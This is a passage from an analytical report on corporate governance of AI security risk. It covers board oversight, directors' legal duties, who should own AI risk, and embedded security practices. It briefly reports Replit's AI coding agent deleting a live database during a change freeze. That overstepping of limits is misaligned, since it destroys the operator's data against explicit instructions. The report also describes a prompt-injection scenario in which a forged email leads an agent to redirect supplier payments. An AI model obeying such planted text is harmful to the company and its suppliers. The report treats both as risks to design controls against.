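Even in a well-kept chain of registers, managers write, combine and rank the entries, so a board that sees only the final profile is relying on management's own account to check management. Suppose the profile describes the purchasing agent as a moderate risk, under control, with a limit of £50,000 a day. The directors will learn that the agent has two accounts only if someone outside that chain tells them, such as an internal auditor, an outside tester, or a CISO who meets the risk committee without the chief executive present. Simple counts also help, such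 as how many exceptions managers have granted and how many are past their expiry date.

*Beyond the Firewall*, Learmount's study at Cambridge Judge Business School, provides the most detailed recent evidence on what boards hear about cyber security. Learmount interviewed 23 people, including CISOs, directors, regulators and risk officers, for 60 to 90 minutes each. He asked them to recount particular events, such as a crisis or a board decision, because general questions tend to produce general answers. The study covers cyber security as a whole, so applying its findings to AI is an inference.

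Interviewees often mentioned three failings in how boards govern cyber risk. First, boards had not stated their risk appetite (one description of it was "implicit, never written down"), so security teams either assumed the worst or protected important data too little. Second, boards judged success by the number of software patches installed and the share of staff who clicked on a fake phishing email. Third, the CISO attended board meetings but had no vote.

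Patch counts are a poor measure of any cyber risk because they show how much work was done, not how much danger remains. They are worse for AI, since no patch removes prompt injection. A board would learn more from knowing what proportion of the agents with access to money have had their limits tested by someone outside the team in the past three months, and what the worst result was. CISOs in the study had more success when they described the consequences for the business. One made a breakthrough by comparing a ransom demand to losing the company's Asia-Pacific operation for a quarter. A bank's deputy CISO told his board that eight hours without its trading platform would cost £30 million.

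Most CISOs are not directors and so have no vote on the board, and a CISO who had one would help to judge her own work. Learmount's explanation points to a more practical grievance than the lack of a vote, which is that security leaders often have no formal authority over the budgets they are supposed to protect. A board can address this without adding a seat by giving the CISO authority to stop a deployment that breaches the board's limits and requiring the chief executive to report any decision to overrule her.

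Good information achieves little if the board rewards people for ignoring it. The head of development security at a financial technology start-up told Learmount, "The board preaches resilience, then rewards speed-to-market above all". Project teams responded by bypassing security checks to meet launch dates. The same could easily happen with AI, where boards are pressing for quick adoption. If the purchasing team's bonus depends on deploying the agent by June, the team has a strong reason not to look for a second account before then.

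The study shows how these failings arise, but not how common they are. Learmount does not claim that his findings are statistically representative, and he warns that participants may have misremembered events. Many participants were security leaders describing boards, and board members might give a different account. ISTARI, a cyber security company that worked with Cambridge on the research, has an interest in boards taking the subject more seriously. Some of the survey figures Learmount quotes are second-hand, including several from LinkedIn articles.

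In a June survey of more than 200 directors of US companies by BDO, an advisory firm, 80% said that their board had "a clear governance framework" for overseeing AI adoption and cyber risk (Geller, 2026, *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness*). That is hard to reconcile with AuditBoard's finding that 63% of organisations had no formal risk appetite or framework for AI. The two surveys asked different people different questions, several months apart, and companies may have made progress in between. But the directors were assessing their own boards, and they may count as a framework something that an auditor would not. A board can check by asking to see its AI limits and the last test of each.

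### What the law asks of directors

Five legal and official texts from the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom show the range of what directors must answer for. None treats AI separately, but their terms are broad enough to cover the AI systems a company depends on. All five date from 2025 or earlier, so a company's lawyers should check for amendments before relying on them.

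The lowest bar is in Delaware, the US state whose law governs many large American companies. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, its Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. The state's Supreme Court confirmed the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Carelessness is not enough. A successful claim needs facts like those in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a suit that the state's Supreme Court allowed to go ahead. In that case, an ice cream maker's board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety before a listeria outbreak that killed three people.

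Shareholders of SolarWinds, a software company, tried to apply the duty to cyber security after hackers hid malicious code in updates that went out to thousands of its customers. They sued the directors on the company's behalf, alleging that the full board had heard nothing about cyber security from its committees for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023. The board had assigned the subject to committees that did function, even if they reported poorly, and the shareholders had not shown bad faith. The Chancery judge also gave weight to the directors not having let the company break the law, and doubted whether failing to watch an ordinary business risk could ever be enough to make directors liable.

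The *Caremark* test contains no exception for AI. After SolarWinds, however, a board that assigned AI security to a committee and then heard little about it would probably escape liability, unless it ignored clear warnings or knowingly let its AI systems break the law. Avoiding liability is a lower standard than good governance, since a board could meet it and still learn of the agent's second account only through press reports.

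Rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023 require publicly traded companies to disclose a cyber security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Their annual reports must also describe how the board oversees cyber risk and what part management plays. Learmount writes that companies must disclose whether the board has cyber expertise, but the SEC dropped that proposal from the final rules, which require companies to describe managers' expertise instead.

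The rules cover information systems that a company owns or uses, so they extend to AI that it rents. They define an incident as an unauthorised occurrence, which the SEC explained can include accidents. An AI agent that exceeded its authority could therefore cause a reportable incident even without an attacker, if the harm was material. According to a commentary from the legal publisher Chambers, the SEC still treats disclosures about cyber security and AI as central to protecting investors, but its enforcement is more selective and concentrates on harm.

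European law is more direct about what directors must do. The NIS2 directive covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, such as energy, transport and health. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve the organisation's cyber security measures and oversee how it carries them out, and allows them to be held liable for the organisation's failures. Members of these bodies must also take training. The exact duties and penalties depend on the country, because a directive takes effect through national laws, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. Article 20 does not mention AI, but the measures must protect the network and information systems that the organisation uses in its work, which would include a hospital's AI system for sorting referrals.

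DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial companies, has applied directly in every member state since January 2025. Article 5 sets out the duties of the board, which DORA calls the management body. The board is ultimately responsible for the company's technology risk. It must set the tolerance for that risk, assign roles, provide a budget, and approve the plans for auditing technology and the policy on using outside suppliers. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date through regular training. If a bank rents a language model to handle customers' payments, these duties cover the model as part of the bank's technology and the supplier as an outside provider. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have further commitments under a separate EU code.

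In April 2025 the UK government published a voluntary Cyber Governance Code of Practice for boards and directors. It has five headings: risk management, strategy, people, incident planning, and assurance and oversight. Under the code, boards should define the company's appetite for cyber risk, agree which senior people own the risks, and receive formal reports at least every quarter, with measures and an agreed tolerance for each measure. Boards should also satisfy themselves that risk assessments account for changes in technology, which would include a decision to give an AI agent access to the company's accounts. The government has a separate code on the security of AI systems for those who build and operate them.

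A company choosing one text as a model for its own board would do best with Article 5 of DORA or the UK code, even if neither binds it, because both turn oversight into tasks that someone can check. Formal compliance still has limits. A central bank regulator told Learmount that boards sometimes treat security frameworks as a talisman, and added, "Attackers don't read ISO", referring to the international standards companies use to certify their security.

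### Do directors need technical expertise?

A board may comply formally with every one of these texts and still not understand what it is approving. Few directors could explain how a language model generates its next word, let alone judge whether a defence against prompt injection works. Nearly half of the directors in BDO's survey thought board members need expertise in cyber security. One of Learmount's interviewees complained that his contact on the board "doesn't know a firewall from a fire drill". Learmount also cites a claim that 5% of companies have a cyber expert on the board, though this figure comes from one of the LinkedIn articles.

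Directors face the same difficulty in other fields. Most could not design a bridge or audit a bank, yet they oversee companies that do both, because they can ask for evidence and compare it with a limit. The useful questions about AI security are ones that a manager can answer only with a fact or a test result. The retailer's directors might ask these:

| Question | Answer that should worry the board | Answer the board can use |
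|---|---|---|
| Which agents can move money, and how much could each lose us in a day? | "Our agents have limited access." | "Six can. The largest could lose £50,000. Internal audit checked the list in September." |
| When did someone last try to make an agent exceed its limit? | "The agent passed its security test." | "In October, 150 times. It failed twice, so we have cut off its access to email." |
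| What has the supplier changed since that test? | "The supplier takes care of updates." | "It released a new version on 3 November. We are staying on the old one until we have repeated the tests." |
| Who disagrees with this report? | "Nobody has raised any concerns." | "The CISO wanted a lower limit. Her reasons are in your papers." |

Directors can tell these answers apart without technical training, but they need the confidence to keep asking and a risk appetite to compare the results against.

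Even when a board asks good questions, it still needs expert help to check the answers. Someone has to judge whether the 150 attempts resembled what a real attacker would do, and managers who know the questions in advance can prepare reassuring answers. The internal auditor is the natural person to check, but in AuditBoard's survey only 28% of internal audit leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. Until that improves, many boards will have to pay for outside testers or advisers who report directly to them.

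A technical director, whose appointment is often suggested, could ask better follow-up questions, but the other directors may then leave the subject to the expert. A board with only one informed and active member provides little oversight. Quinn and colleagues, in the 2023 guide, list groupthink and overconfidence among the biases that distort judgements about threats, and deferring to a single specialist makes both more likely.

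Training for the whole board avoids that problem. Several CISOs told Learmount that their directors asked much better questions after attending outside workshops on cyber governance. This is weak evidence, because the CISOs were relying on memory and wanted more attention from their boards, but training is cheap and both NIS2 and DORA already require it. NIST (2026) also published a draft security handbook for executives in October, the first revision since 2006. Trained directors will still know far less than the engineers, so the company needs people who are technically skilled enough to test the engineers' answers and independent enough of the engineers to tell the board when an answer is wrong.

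## Who owns AI security risk

"Owning" an AI risk can mean doing the security work, answering for the result, having the authority to stop the system, or paying for the controls. At the retailer, a different person has each of these roles for the purchasing agent. A security engineer maintains the agent's account and spending cap, the CISO answers to the board if the agent pays a fraudster, the head of purchasing decides whether the agent runs, and the finance director pays for its tests and monitoring. All four could truthfully say they own the risk, so a company that says only that someone "owns AI risk" has not settled which role that person has.

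Formally, a *risk owner* is the named person who answers for a risk and has the authority to accept, reduce or refuse it. ISO's 2009 risk vocabulary, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*, also requires both "accountability and authority". In US federal agencies, NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* requires a senior official to decide whether the risk from operating a system is acceptable. Older NIST wording in Tenable's *CA 6* adds that this official either oversees the system's budget or takes responsibility for the operations the system supports. The official does not have to do the security work, which many people can share.

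The owner should also be an individual rather than a department. *Risk Ownership and Accountability*, from the textbook publisher Packt, warns that making a department accountable lets everyone in it avoid ownership.

### When one person answers and another decides

Suppose the retailer's CISO answers for any loss the purchasing agent causes, but only the head of purchasing can change or stop the agent. In October the CISO discovers the second account and asks the head of purchasing to close it. She refuses to do so until January, because the agent needs both accounts to keep up with Christmas orders. In November the agent pays a false supplier £100,000, and the board dismisses the CISO. By keeping the account open, the head of purchasing stood to get the credit for full shelves while risking the CISO's job rather than her own. The account may well stay open, since she has learned nothing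 from the loss.

The opposite mismatch is also harmful. If a CISO could stop any agent but never had to answer for empty shelves, she would have little reason to approve a useful one, so departments would have a reason to hide theirs from her.

Splitting the budget causes a less visible problem, which can be quantified with Choi's model. The model treats the company as a single decision-maker. Suppose instead that departments choose how much AI to deploy and count only its benefits and the cost of fitting it into their work, while the CISO's budget covers everything else. With the earlier figures for the weaker system (λ = 4, μ = 6, θ = 1), departments deploy AI until adding more would bring them no net benefit, at α = θ + μ = 7. The best level for the company is 4. Even if the CISO then spends the optimal amount on defence, the company's profit falls from 8 to 3.5.

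If authority rises with capability, departments using the better system (θ = 4) choose a deployment level of 10 instead of 3, which turns a profit of 4.5 into a loss of 20. The figures are illustrative, but they show why departments deploy too much AI when security is free to them. In the model, charging each department for its own controls and losses would correct this.

Authority can also shift without anyone deciding that it should. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks. One participant described how colleagues come to trust a language model and skip reviews because it is easier, so that the model gradually makes more of the decisions. The manager may then still have authority on paper but no longer use it. Another participant asked whether the analyst, the manager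 or the CISO would be responsible for the model's mistake.

### Who holds the job now

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey by IANS, which sells research and advice to security leaders, and Artico Search, which recruits them. In *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, Hinton (2026) reports that 514 CISOs answered the survey's questions on AI, including which executive had primary accountability for AI governance in their company.

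| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO is accountable | CIO is accountable | Most common holder | Dedicated head of AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | CISO | 6% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | CIO | 9% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) | 18% |

Between 15% and 19% of CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. (*CISOs lag on AI governance as board oversight trails* (Lagonsin, 2026) puts the lower figure at 14%.) The fall in the CISO's share between small and medium-sized companies is large enough to take seriously. The ranking at the largest companies is much less certain, because only 73 CISOs there answered and the chief AI officer led the CIO by about three responses.

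AI governance is broader than AI security. It includes decisions such as whether the company may use AI to screen job applicants and who is accountable if the system treats them unfairly. A CISO who is not accountable for those decisions may still be accountable for keeping attackers out of the screening system, so the 7% figure does not mean that CISOs at large companies have handed AI security to someone else.

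Many of them seem to be organising it within their own teams. Among the largest companies, 65% have a head of AI security, a security leader responsible for AI risk. Only 18% have made it a dedicated post, and the other 47% combine it with another leadership job. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) makes the role look rare in smaller companies because its figures, 9% of medium-sized companies and 6% of small ones, cover only dedicated posts. According to Hinton, another 38% of companies under $1 billion combine the role with other work, for a total of 44%.

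A board cannot tell from the title alone whether the person holding it can stop a deployment or only advise on one. Artico would also benefit from a market for new security executives, though Nick Kakolowski, IANS's research director, told Lagonsin that not every company needs to build a function from scratch.

Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It reports that 96% of CISOs are "responsible for AI governance and risk management". Splunk, which sells security software, surveyed 650 CISOs in July and August 2025, so the sample and date differ from those of IANS, but the wording probably explains more of the gap. A CISO who sits on a committee that vets AI tools is responsible for some of the work, but may not be the executive with primary accountability for the result. A board that heard only the 96% figure might wrongly conclude that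 its CISO had that accountability.

### The candidates

IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) makes the boldest claim for the CISO, stating that "the AI mission belongs to the CISO". It argues that security leaders combine technical depth, experience with risk and a view across departments. IANS's customers are CISOs, so it has an interest in flattering them, but the argument has some merit. Prompt injection and stolen credentials are security problems, and the CISO's staff will have to deal with an attack whoever owns the risk.

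However, accepting a risk means weighing possible losses against possible gains, and a CISO can estimate the losses an agent might cause much better than the money it might earn. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told a conference in October that the CISO rarely owns the business risk of deploying AI. He wants CISOs to interpret that risk and make sure the company's leaders know who owns it (Poireault, 2026, *AI Is Turning CISOs Into Business-Risk Translators*).

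The CIO controls many of the systems involved in AI security. BCG's *Cybersecurity at AI Speed Requires Synchronization* describes an arrangement in which the CISO sets policies and technology teams are responsible for carrying out many of them, including patching, system settings and account management. If an AI agent starts making unusual payments, the CIO's staff may be able to revoke its access fastest. This is a good reason to give the CIO much of the work, but a weaker reason to let the CIO accept the risk, because companies tend to judge CIOs by whether new systems arrive on time and keep running. Where the CISO reports to the CIO, a warning about an AI system also has to go through the person who installed it.

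A chief AI officer can see every AI project in the company, so might notice that 20 agents in different departments depend on one supplier's model. *Who Owns AI Risk*, by the advisory firm Cherry Bekaert, would put this officer in charge of AI strategy, oversight and deployment. But even this scheme leaves AI security to the CISO, gives regulation and supplier risk to a third executive, and makes the chief executive the final point of escalation. It also makes the same person responsible for deploying AI and overseeing it.

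In an interview for *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026), Accenture's head of cyber intelligence, Ryan Whelan, suggested a different kind of post, held by a single executive who examines the risk of AI systems daily with the board's full support. The CISO could fill it, but so could someone else. Whelan compares the job to the brakes on a car and admits that the holder may face "an uphill battle", so he recommends drawing on the general counsel and the chief risk officer. A chief AI officer with deployment targets would be badly placed for the job, because she would have to slow projects that count towards those targets.

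The last candidate is the head of the business unit, such as the head of purchasing. Packt recommends tying each risk to the person who runs the business process, and its companion text, *Risk owners and control owners*, recommends an owner senior enough to provide the budget. The head of purchasing benefits from the agent, knows what a day without it would cost, and can reorganise her department's work so that the agent needs less access. But she knows the least about security of the four candidates, and some of the damage could fall on people outside her department, for instance if the agent leaked customer records that the whole company relies on.

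The strongest arrangement makes each business head responsible for the risk of their own agent, but only up to the tolerance the board has approved. The CISO answers for the security rules, the quality of the warnings she gives and the controls her staff run, and she can stop an agent that breaks the board's limits. The CIO's staff do much of the technical work. One executive has to answer for risks that cross departments, such as the shared model behind 20 agents, because no business head can accept or reduce those alone. That executive's time and authority to do this matter more than their title. In a small company it will often be the CISO, because there are few other executives.

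The consultancy Deloitte similarly recommends a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant use of AI, with one person accountable for the outcome and a map of who may approve the system and who may pause it. The CISO helps to define the controls without becoming "the default owner of the business outcome". But with three people called "owner", it could easily become unclear again who owns the risk, unless the map also shows which of them answers to the board.

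### Blame without authority

CISOs have reason to be wary of taking ownership of AI risk. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warned in October that they could be blamed for incidents they cannot prevent. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) complains that companies rolled out generative AI so fast that security teams became "responsible for decisions they didn't make". Echelon Risk + Cyber, a consultancy, observes that most CISOs are not present when purchasing staff choose AI tools or a department decides how to use them, though it does not present this as a measured finding.

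Some survey evidence of the mismatch appears in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (Erwin, 2026), an opinion article by the CISO of Fastly, which sells web security services. Fastly found that 73% of organisations hold the CISO ultimately accountable for a breach. Yet IT operations staff help to manage incidents at 69% of organisations, slightly more than the 64% where cyber security teams do. Respondents split evenly, 43% to 43%, on whether ownership was clear.

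In Splunk's survey, 78% of CISOs also worried about their personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. One likely cause was the SolarWinds breach, which led to the shareholders' suit against the company's directors and a case against its CISO, Timothy Brown. In October 2023 the SEC accused Brown and the company of misleading investors about its security. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the SEC's first cyber security enforcement action against an individual CISO.

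A judge threw out most of the claims in July 2024. The rest concerned a statement on the company's website about its passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped them in November 2025, after Splunk's survey. Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that executives can still face cases over misrepresentation, negligence or failures of oversight. The claims against Brown rested mainly on what he and the company had said about security, so a CISO should be especially careful about signing a statement that the company's AI agents are secure.

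In reply to the objection, Erwin argues that companies can match authority to accountability. Boards should ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with a risk, and who accepted the risk if action had to wait. In Fastly's survey, 94% of organisations were changing their policies because of CISO liability. Some of these changes give the CISO a clearer role or more support. Others add legal protection, which may be fair to the CISO but, as Erwin points out, does not patch systems.

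A smaller IANS and Artico survey, of 113 CISOs in April and May, gives this reply some support. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 81% of the CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years controlled the AI security budget, compared with 50% of the pessimists. Clear ownership of AI governance was also more common among the optimists, at 74% against 40%. But an optimistic CISO's company is not necessarily more secure, and good management might produce both the optimism and the clear ownership. The survey cannot show that giving a pessimistic CISO the budget would prevent any attacks.

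Fastly's comparison of companies has the same weakness. Half of "AI-first" organisations lacked clear accountability, compared with 23% of others, and 44% said attackers had exploited AI in their latest incident, compared with 6%. But companies that use more AI give attackers more of it to exploit, however well they assign responsibility.

The reply is right in principle, but a company can't carry it out just by giving the CISO more power. To control every decision that might lead to an AI incident, she would have to choose suppliers, approve budgets and redesign other departments' work, in effect running much of the company. A more realistic approach is to also narrow what she answers for. In the retailer's case, the head of purchasing would sign for keeping the second account open until January, with the possible loss of £100,000 written beside her name. The CISO would answer for finding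 the account, explaining the danger and telling the risk committee if the risk exceeded the board's limit. If she missed the account through poor testing, she would answer for that too. Managers' signatures can become a routine way to shift blame, so the board should check whether managers ever change their plans after seeing the possible loss.

### A supplier switches on an AI feature

Suppose the retailer has used the same accounting software for six years. The supplier then adds an AI assistant that reads incoming invoices and prepares payments, and turns it on for every customer. As with an update to a rented model, the change doesn't trigger an approval procedure at the retailer.

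The supplier can't accept a risk on the retailer's behalf, and it doesn't know the board's rule on agents that make payments. It may owe compensation for a defect, depending on the contract. However, in the interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some participants felt certain that accountability ultimately lay with the AI provider, and staff in areas such as marketing tended to assign it to outside providers or the compliance department.

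The finance director is the better owner, because the software serves her department and she can decide whether the assistant is worth having. Gartner's *FAQs Evolving Insights on AI Risk and Governance for CISOs* likewise makes the business owner the point of contact for a supplier, responsible for telling others in the company about major changes at the supplier. But she may never read the release notes, or may read them and see only a convenient new feature. The CIO's staff, who administer the software, are more likely to notice and can turn the assistant off the same day. The CISO's role is to make that standard practice, so that new AI functions stay off until a named person accepts them.

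If the supplier provides no off switch, stopping the assistant could mean stopping all the company's payments. That decision is too large for the CISO to make alone, so she should take it to the chief executive.

### A business unit builds an agent without telling security

Suppose the retailer's marketing team builds an agent that reads 40,000 customer records and emails discounts to customers. It runs on an employee's login. The board's limit is 10,000 records, but nobody in marketing has checked it, and the CISO has never heard of the agent.

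The head of marketing should answer for the agent, even if she did not know about it either, because her staff built it and her department gains from the sales. Making the CISO answer for it would reward concealment, because marketing could take credit for the agent's success and leave security with the blame for a leak. The CISO should still answer for whether the company can find hidden agents and whether the approved route is quick enough that people will use it. The CISO also needs authority to cut off the agent at once, before anyone has settled who owns it. It can go back into use once the head of marketing has accepted the risk and reduced its access to within the board's limit.

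Telling the security team would not have guaranteed safety. ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious* describes an agent that a company's own security team had set up, which let thousands of employees see financial models and internal messages because of a wrong setting. This is a vendor's anecdote about an unnamed company, but it illustrates a gap in the usual arrangement. When security staff deploy an agent for their own use, the CISO owns its risk as the business head, and someone outside her team has to check it.

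Gartner's *Data Security Has an Architecture Problem, Not a Governance Problem* (2026) argues that fragmented security architecture better explains apparent disputes over decision rights between security, data and privacy leaders. The marketing agent case partly supports this, because a perfect list of owners would not have revealed an agent that used a person's login. But once the CISO had found it, the company would still need to know who could shut it down and who could accept the risk of restarting it.

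Deloitte suggests tracking the percentage of AI agents that have an assigned owner, but this figure would count only the agents on the organisation's list. The retailer could report 100% while the marketing agent was running. The directors should therefore also ask the CISO how many undeclared agents she has found since the last report and how she looked for them.

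## Embedded management: handling the risk where AI is built and used

A department head can answer for an AI agent's risk only if somebody in her department manages that risk day to day. Embedded management gives this work to the teams that build, buy or run the system. However, companies use "embedded" for three arrangements. The delivery team may own the risk, security specialists may work in the team but report elsewhere, or engineers may build controls into the system or its release process.

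### One request under three arrangements

Suppose the retailer's suppliers email it whenever their delivery contacts change, and a clerk types the new details into the supplier file. The purchasing team wants its agent to do this instead, so the agent would need permission to edit the file, which also holds the suppliers' bank details. If an attacker hid an instruction in an email, the agent might redirect a supplier's payments to the attacker's account.

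If the delivery team owns the risk, the purchasing team handles the request itself. Its engineer knows that the agent only has to change a contact's name, phone number and email address, and she can limit the permission to those fields the same afternoon. But if granting access to the whole file is quicker, she may do that instead, and nobody outside the team may notice until an audit. *Distribute security ownership*, by Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends that application teams own certain security aspects of their applications. Under AWS's *SEC11-BP08 Build a program that embeds security ownership in workload teams*, the security team still validates those teams' decisions in a review.

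A security specialist who sits in the purchasing team would hear about the request early, but the CISO would appraise her work and set her pay. She might ask how the agent will tell a real email from a forged one. If the head of purchasing insists on full access, the specialist can take the disagreement to the CISO. The company has to decide in advance whether she can also block the change. AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership* suggests that, where reporting lines and accountability are important, embedding security engineers can work better than training developers. Finding enough of them is difficult because, AWS reports, security professionals take much longer to hire than other technical staff.

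A built-in control uses the permission system to enforce the board's rule that an agent reading outside material may not change bank details without a named employee's approval. The agent can edit contact details, but the system sends any change to bank details to a clerk. The rule applies regardless of deadlines or who makes the request. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), an IBM engineer proposes applying this principle to all of a company's agents. The AI would propose an action, a separate layer would authorise it, and no other layer could widen the agent's permissions on its own. The model is conceptual, and Goujon reports no measurements.

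A built-in rule covers only what its author foresaw. If a rule stops an AI agent from changing suppliers' bank details but the agent can still create suppliers, an attacker could have it add a new one with the attacker's own details. Someone therefore has to own the rule, test it and decide on exceptions.

### Security work inside the team

The work starts with *threat modelling*, in which the team works out what an attacker might want, how they could get it and what would stop them. At AWS, developers and central security staff do this together, looking for threats that have no documented remedy and threats that nobody has considered. For the supplier file, the team would trace a false email to a changed bank account and then to a payment. At the design stage, the team could decide that the agent will only draft changes to bank details and that a clerk will confirm each one by phoning the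 supplier. Making this decision after launch would mean rebuilding the agent and retraining the staff.

In a *permission review*, the team lists everything the agent can reach, the reason for each permission and the date it lapses. The team should review the permissions as a set, because reading email, editing supplier records and issuing payments may each seem reasonable but together are enough to commit fraud. Read access can also be dangerous. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, warn that an AI system with read-only access to security logs can expose private data through broad searches. It may also read text that an attacker has planted in the logs.

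Security tests then become part of the release process, and the company's software blocks any version that fails. The tests should run again whenever the team changes the agent's instructions, tools, permissions or model. In July 2026 AWS published a framework of this kind for AI agents that write software. Some of its controls shape the code as the agent writes it, and others check the code before it goes into use. De La Cruz and colleagues recommend increasingly realistic trials, from replaying past cases to "shadow mode", in which the system works alongside staff without acting on its conclusions. The purchasing agent might spend two weeks proposing changes to the supplier file while the clerk continues to make the actual changes. De La Cruz and colleagues have not yet shown that their own design works in production.

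After launch, someone in the team has to be on call to answer alarms. Conventional alarms detect errors and overloads, but an agent that acts on a forged email may produce neither. The team also needs alarms triggered by the agent's actions, such as adding a new bank account for an existing supplier. Whoever is on call needs the authority to stop the agent, because finding a manager could take an hour.

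The team must also be able to *roll back* the agent, or return it to an earlier version. This does not undo what the agent has already done. If it changed 60 suppliers' bank details before the alarm, restoring last week's version will leave all 60 wrong, and finance may already have sent money to some of the wrong accounts. The team therefore has to record the old value with each change, and someone needs authority to correct the records and stop payments in both departments.

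Disagreements need an escalation route that a manager cannot block. For instance, the retailer could let anyone on the purchasing team refer a permission to the CISO, who must reply within two working days. The permission would stay on hold until she does.

Pay and promotion affect whether people do any of this properly. Suppose the team's leader will get a £5,000 bonus if the new feature launches by June, but a full permission review would take until July. Launching without the review adds a 10% chance of a £100,000 fraud, so it costs the company £10,000 on average. If the company takes back the bonus only when a fraud occurs, the leader loses an average of £500 by skipping the review, while waiting for it would cost her the whole £5,000.

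Attacks are too rare for penalties afterwards to have much effect. The leader's bonus should instead depend on something the company can verify before launch, such as whether someone outside the team has checked the permissions. The company would also have to move the deadline when the check finds a real problem, or the leader would have reason to look for a lenient checker.

### Iyer's risk architecture for AI teams

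Each of these tasks needs a named person, but a conventional software team may have nobody in the right position. Iyer (2026) argues in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* that software teams usually assign risk by component, so whoever owns a piece of code is responsible for its faults. An agent can cause harm without any single component being at fault, either through a sequence of individually acceptable steps or through output that another team's software misinterprets. Iyer therefore assigns owners to five "surfaces" where such failures occur.

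| Surface | Owner | Warning to watch for | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool the agent uses | Owner of the tool | The tool does something other than what it declares | Disable the tool or fix its version |
| The agent's sequence of actions | Owner of the agent or workflow | An action outside the agent's permitted scope | Stop the run and isolate the workflow |
| Output that another team's system uses | One owner, named jointly by both teams | The output varies more than usual or changes form | Roll back and correct the records in both teams |
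| The model version | Owner of the model | Behaviour drifts or quality falls | Return to an earlier model after checking the effect on others |
| Changes that nobody announced | Owner of changes | The supplier, instructions, tools or stored data have changed | Freeze the system |

The scheme gives the team's manager a practical list, and in a small team one person could own several of the surfaces. Iyer described three types of team in code (conventional, mixed and "AI-native") and calculated how well each would handle a set of failures, but did not try the scheme on real teams. For each failure, a team gets 0 to 2 points each for detecting it, containing it and having a clear owner to escalate it to. A total of 2 or less out of 6 counts as low coverage.

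In one scenario, a team updates a model whose output another team's software treats as exact. The average output stays the same, but individual results vary more. Neither team's alarms go off, so detection scores 0. The first team can restore the old model once somebody finds the cause, so containment scores 1. Escalation scores 0 because neither team owns the connection between them. If the second team's software allowed for uncertain output, the total would rise from 1 to 3.

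The median score was 4.5 for the conventional team, 4 for the mixed team and 3 for the AI-native team. The AI-native team had five failures with low coverage, and the other teams had none. Assigning owners for its tools, action sequences and boundary with other teams removed all five.

This last result is weaker than it looks, because one of the three scores measures whether a failure has a clear owner, and naming owners is bound to raise it. The medians also cover different sets of failures. Iyer left out any failure that a team's systems could not suffer, and so scored the conventional team on four and the AI-native team on 15. When Iyer scored every team on every failure, the conventional team did worst. Excluding impossible failures is reasonable, but it means the paper compares teams facing different dangers. Coverage of attacks and privacy failures was about the same in all three types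 of team. The decline came from failures involving agents' own actions, unannounced changes, unclear ownership and boundaries between teams, some of which concern reliability rather than security.

Iyer acknowledges these limits and describes the results as derived, not observed. They depend on the premise that AI teams currently lack owners for the new surfaces. To support this premise, Iyer matched the categories to public incidents, such as one in which Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database during a change freeze. Iyer also questioned three senior engineering managers, who recognised the dimensions, failures and findings in 90 of 94 ratings. The incidents show that such failures happen, but neither they nor a panel of three can show how many teams lack owners or whether naming owners prevents losses.

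### Microsoft's deputy CISOs

Two large technology companies have published accounts of embedded programmes they run. Both programmes cover security in general rather than AI alone.

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 after a series of damaging breaches, including one in which hackers associated with the Chinese government read US government emails. According to TechRepublic, a federal review board concluded in April 2024 that this intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's culture gave too little priority to security. Microsoft responded in May, in *Security above all else* (2024), by tying part of senior leaders' pay to progress on security plans and milestones. In September it announced 13 deputy CISOs and made security part of performance reviews, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft focused on cybersecurity brings in 13 new deputy CISOs* (2024).

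The number of deputies soon rose to 14. According to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, each reports to the global CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy, and where relevant also to the head of the product. Reporting to the product head keeps the deputy close to the engineers' decisions, and reporting to the CISO lets the deputy escalate a warning that the product head ignores. Mark Russinovich, one of the deputies, said that some risk decisions need deep expertise and long conversations with engineering leaders, which one CISO could not manage for the whole company.

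Some deputies also hold senior roles in the engineering they oversee. Russinovich is both chief technology officer and deputy CISO of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft introduced Igor Sakhnov as both head of engineering for its identity products and deputy CISO for identity risks. These deputies can turn a security concern into an engineering decision quickly, but they may have to challenge work that they lead. Microsoft keeps some checks more separate from the work these deputies lead. Its red teams, which attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, report directly to Tsyganskiy, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense*.

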